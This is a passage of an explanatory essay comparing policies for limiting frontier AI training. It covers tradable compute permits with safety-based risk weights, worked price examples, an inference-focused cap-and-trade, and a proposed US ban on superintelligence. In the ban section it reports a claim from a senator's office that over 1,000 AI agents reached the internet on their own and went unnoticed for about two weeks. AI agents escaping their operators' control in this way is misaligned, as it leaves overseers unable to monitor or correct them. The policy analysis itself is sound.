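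*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Joel Christoph, World Economic Forum, February 2026) proposes tradable permits for compute. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap their total compute. Developers would need permits for the compute they use in these runs, and could trade them. Independent evaluators would examine each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings would raise or lower the number of permits the developer needs per unit of compute. Inspectors would carry out random audits, and penalties would rise with repeated violations.

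Bank regulators already apply a similar rule by making banks hold more capital against riskier loans. Christoph would auction the permits and spend some of the money on auditors and safety research in countries that lack them.

In a permit market, trading sets the price. Suppose there are two companies and 100 permits, each allowing one unit of compute. At a permit price of P dollars, company A wants to use 100 − P units and company B wants to use 60 − P. At $20, the companies want 120 permits between them and bid the price up. At $40, they want only 80, so the price falls. It settles at $30, where A uses 70 units and B uses 30. If each company started with 50 free permits, B would sell 20 of them to A for $600.

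Now suppose a breakthrough leads A to want 20 more units at every price. The permit price rises to $40, A uses 80 units and B uses 20, so total compute stays at 100. Under a levy of $30, total compute would have risen to 120 and stayed there until the government changed the rate.

Risk weights change both the price and the total. The next table goes back to the companies' original demand.

| Permits needed per unit | Permit price | A's compute | B's compute | Total compute |
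|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1, B: 1 | $30 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| A: 1, B: 2 | $24 | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| A: ½, B: 1 | $8 | 96 | 52 | 148 |

In the second row, evaluators find B's safeguards weak and double its permit requirement. B cuts its training by more than half, which gives it a good reason to improve its safeguards. In the third row, they halve A's requirement as a reward. A then frees so many permits that the price collapses, and B can train far more without becoming any safer. The cap applies to weighted compute, so if evaluators are too generous, total compute can rise well above the level the regulator intended. A separate limit on unweighted compute would prevent this.

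The small number of companies is a problem here too. A rich company could buy permits it doesn't need, just to stop a rival from training. This is much harder in carbon markets, because they have thousands of buyers.

*AI Cap-and-Trade*, by Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi, uses the same name for a scheme with a different purpose. Their aims are to save energy and to help universities and small companies compete. They would regulate only the computing that serves users, because they think a cap on development would be harsh and would damage research. The government would give out the allowances for free:

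allowance = company's own computing × benchmark power per FLOP × an adjustment factor

Companies could sell spare allowances or save them for later years. With an adjustment factor of 1, a company that needs 20 per cent less power per FLOP than the benchmark gets enough allowances to do 25 per cent more computing than before. The scheme therefore rewards efficiency without fixing the total amount of computing.

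Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies in their economic model use less compute under the permit scheme. For example, if doubling an AI model's compute halves its error and the permit price equals the running cost, a company uses 29 per cent less compute. But they take the permit price as given, so a tax of the same size would have the same effect. Since the scheme does not cover training, it does little about the dangers that a levy on frontier training would address.

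### When permits cost nothing

Permits have no effect if the regulator issues too many. In the two-company example, the companies would use 160 units if permits were free. If the regulator issues 170, nobody needs to buy any and the price falls to zero. A levy still discourages compute use when the government has overestimated demand.

The European Union's carbon market opened in 2005. Christoph recounts that regulators gave out too many permits, prices crashed and critics declared the market a failure. Regulators then tightened the cap, and the market recovered. Emissions covered by the scheme have since fallen by about 47 per cent, though other policies and cheaper renewable energy probably account for part of that fall.

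A regulator would find it even harder to forecast demand for AI training, which has been growing four- or fivefold a year. A cap that seemed strict in January could be loose by December if growth slowed, or extremely expensive if it sped up. Better methods would also let companies do more with each permit. The regulator would therefore have to keep revising the cap, searching for the right quantity instead of the right price. A minimum price, like the one in Harris and Pizer's simulated permit market, would still give companies some reason to limit their compute when the cap was too loose.

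Saved permits are also dangerous because a company could put aside three years of spare permits and use them all on one giant training run. The timing of carbon emissions hardly matters, but a single large run may be the most dangerous use of AI compute. Permits for training should therefore expire at the end of the year or come with a limit, like Calero's, on single runs.

### A ban

Under a levy or a permit market, a company that pays enough may build AI more capable than humans. Some people think no payment should allow this. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, who had also called for a token tax, announced a bill to ban building such AI permanently. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

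*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Besides banning superintelligence, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

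The best reason for a ban is that a tax makes sense only when someone can limit or repair the damage. If a company loses control of a system that can overpower people, the tax it has paid helps no one. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, argues that companies are already losing control. It says that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet by themselves, and that the company took nearly two weeks to discover this. Calero also worries that under a price, the companies willing to pay the most may be the most dangerous.

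Supporters of a ban don't need to assume that the loss would be infinite. One objection to refusing any price is that it makes this assumption, which taken literally would rule out even a one-in-a-billion risk, including the risk from safety research on powerful models. But the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model weighs the risk against the benefits, and would also ban superintelligence if its risk were anywhere near the median AI researcher's estimate for AI in general.

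A more practical reply is that a ban needs a line that officials can enforce. They can't test whether a model exceeds human abilities until a company has trained it, and by then the danger may already exist. The bill's pause would avoid this problem for a time, but the new agency would eventually have to decide which training runs to allow.

Keep the Future Human, a website that argues against building superintelligence, says that limits should be hard and as unambiguous as possible, so that rivals can check on each other. It proposes capping both the computation that goes into a neural network and the rate of computation.

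Supporters also disagree about whether a ban should ever end. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of another bill, quotes a call backed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. Sanders and Casar's ban has no such condition. Under either version, companies could approach the line as fast as they liked once the pause was over, unless a levy or a rising cap slowed them.
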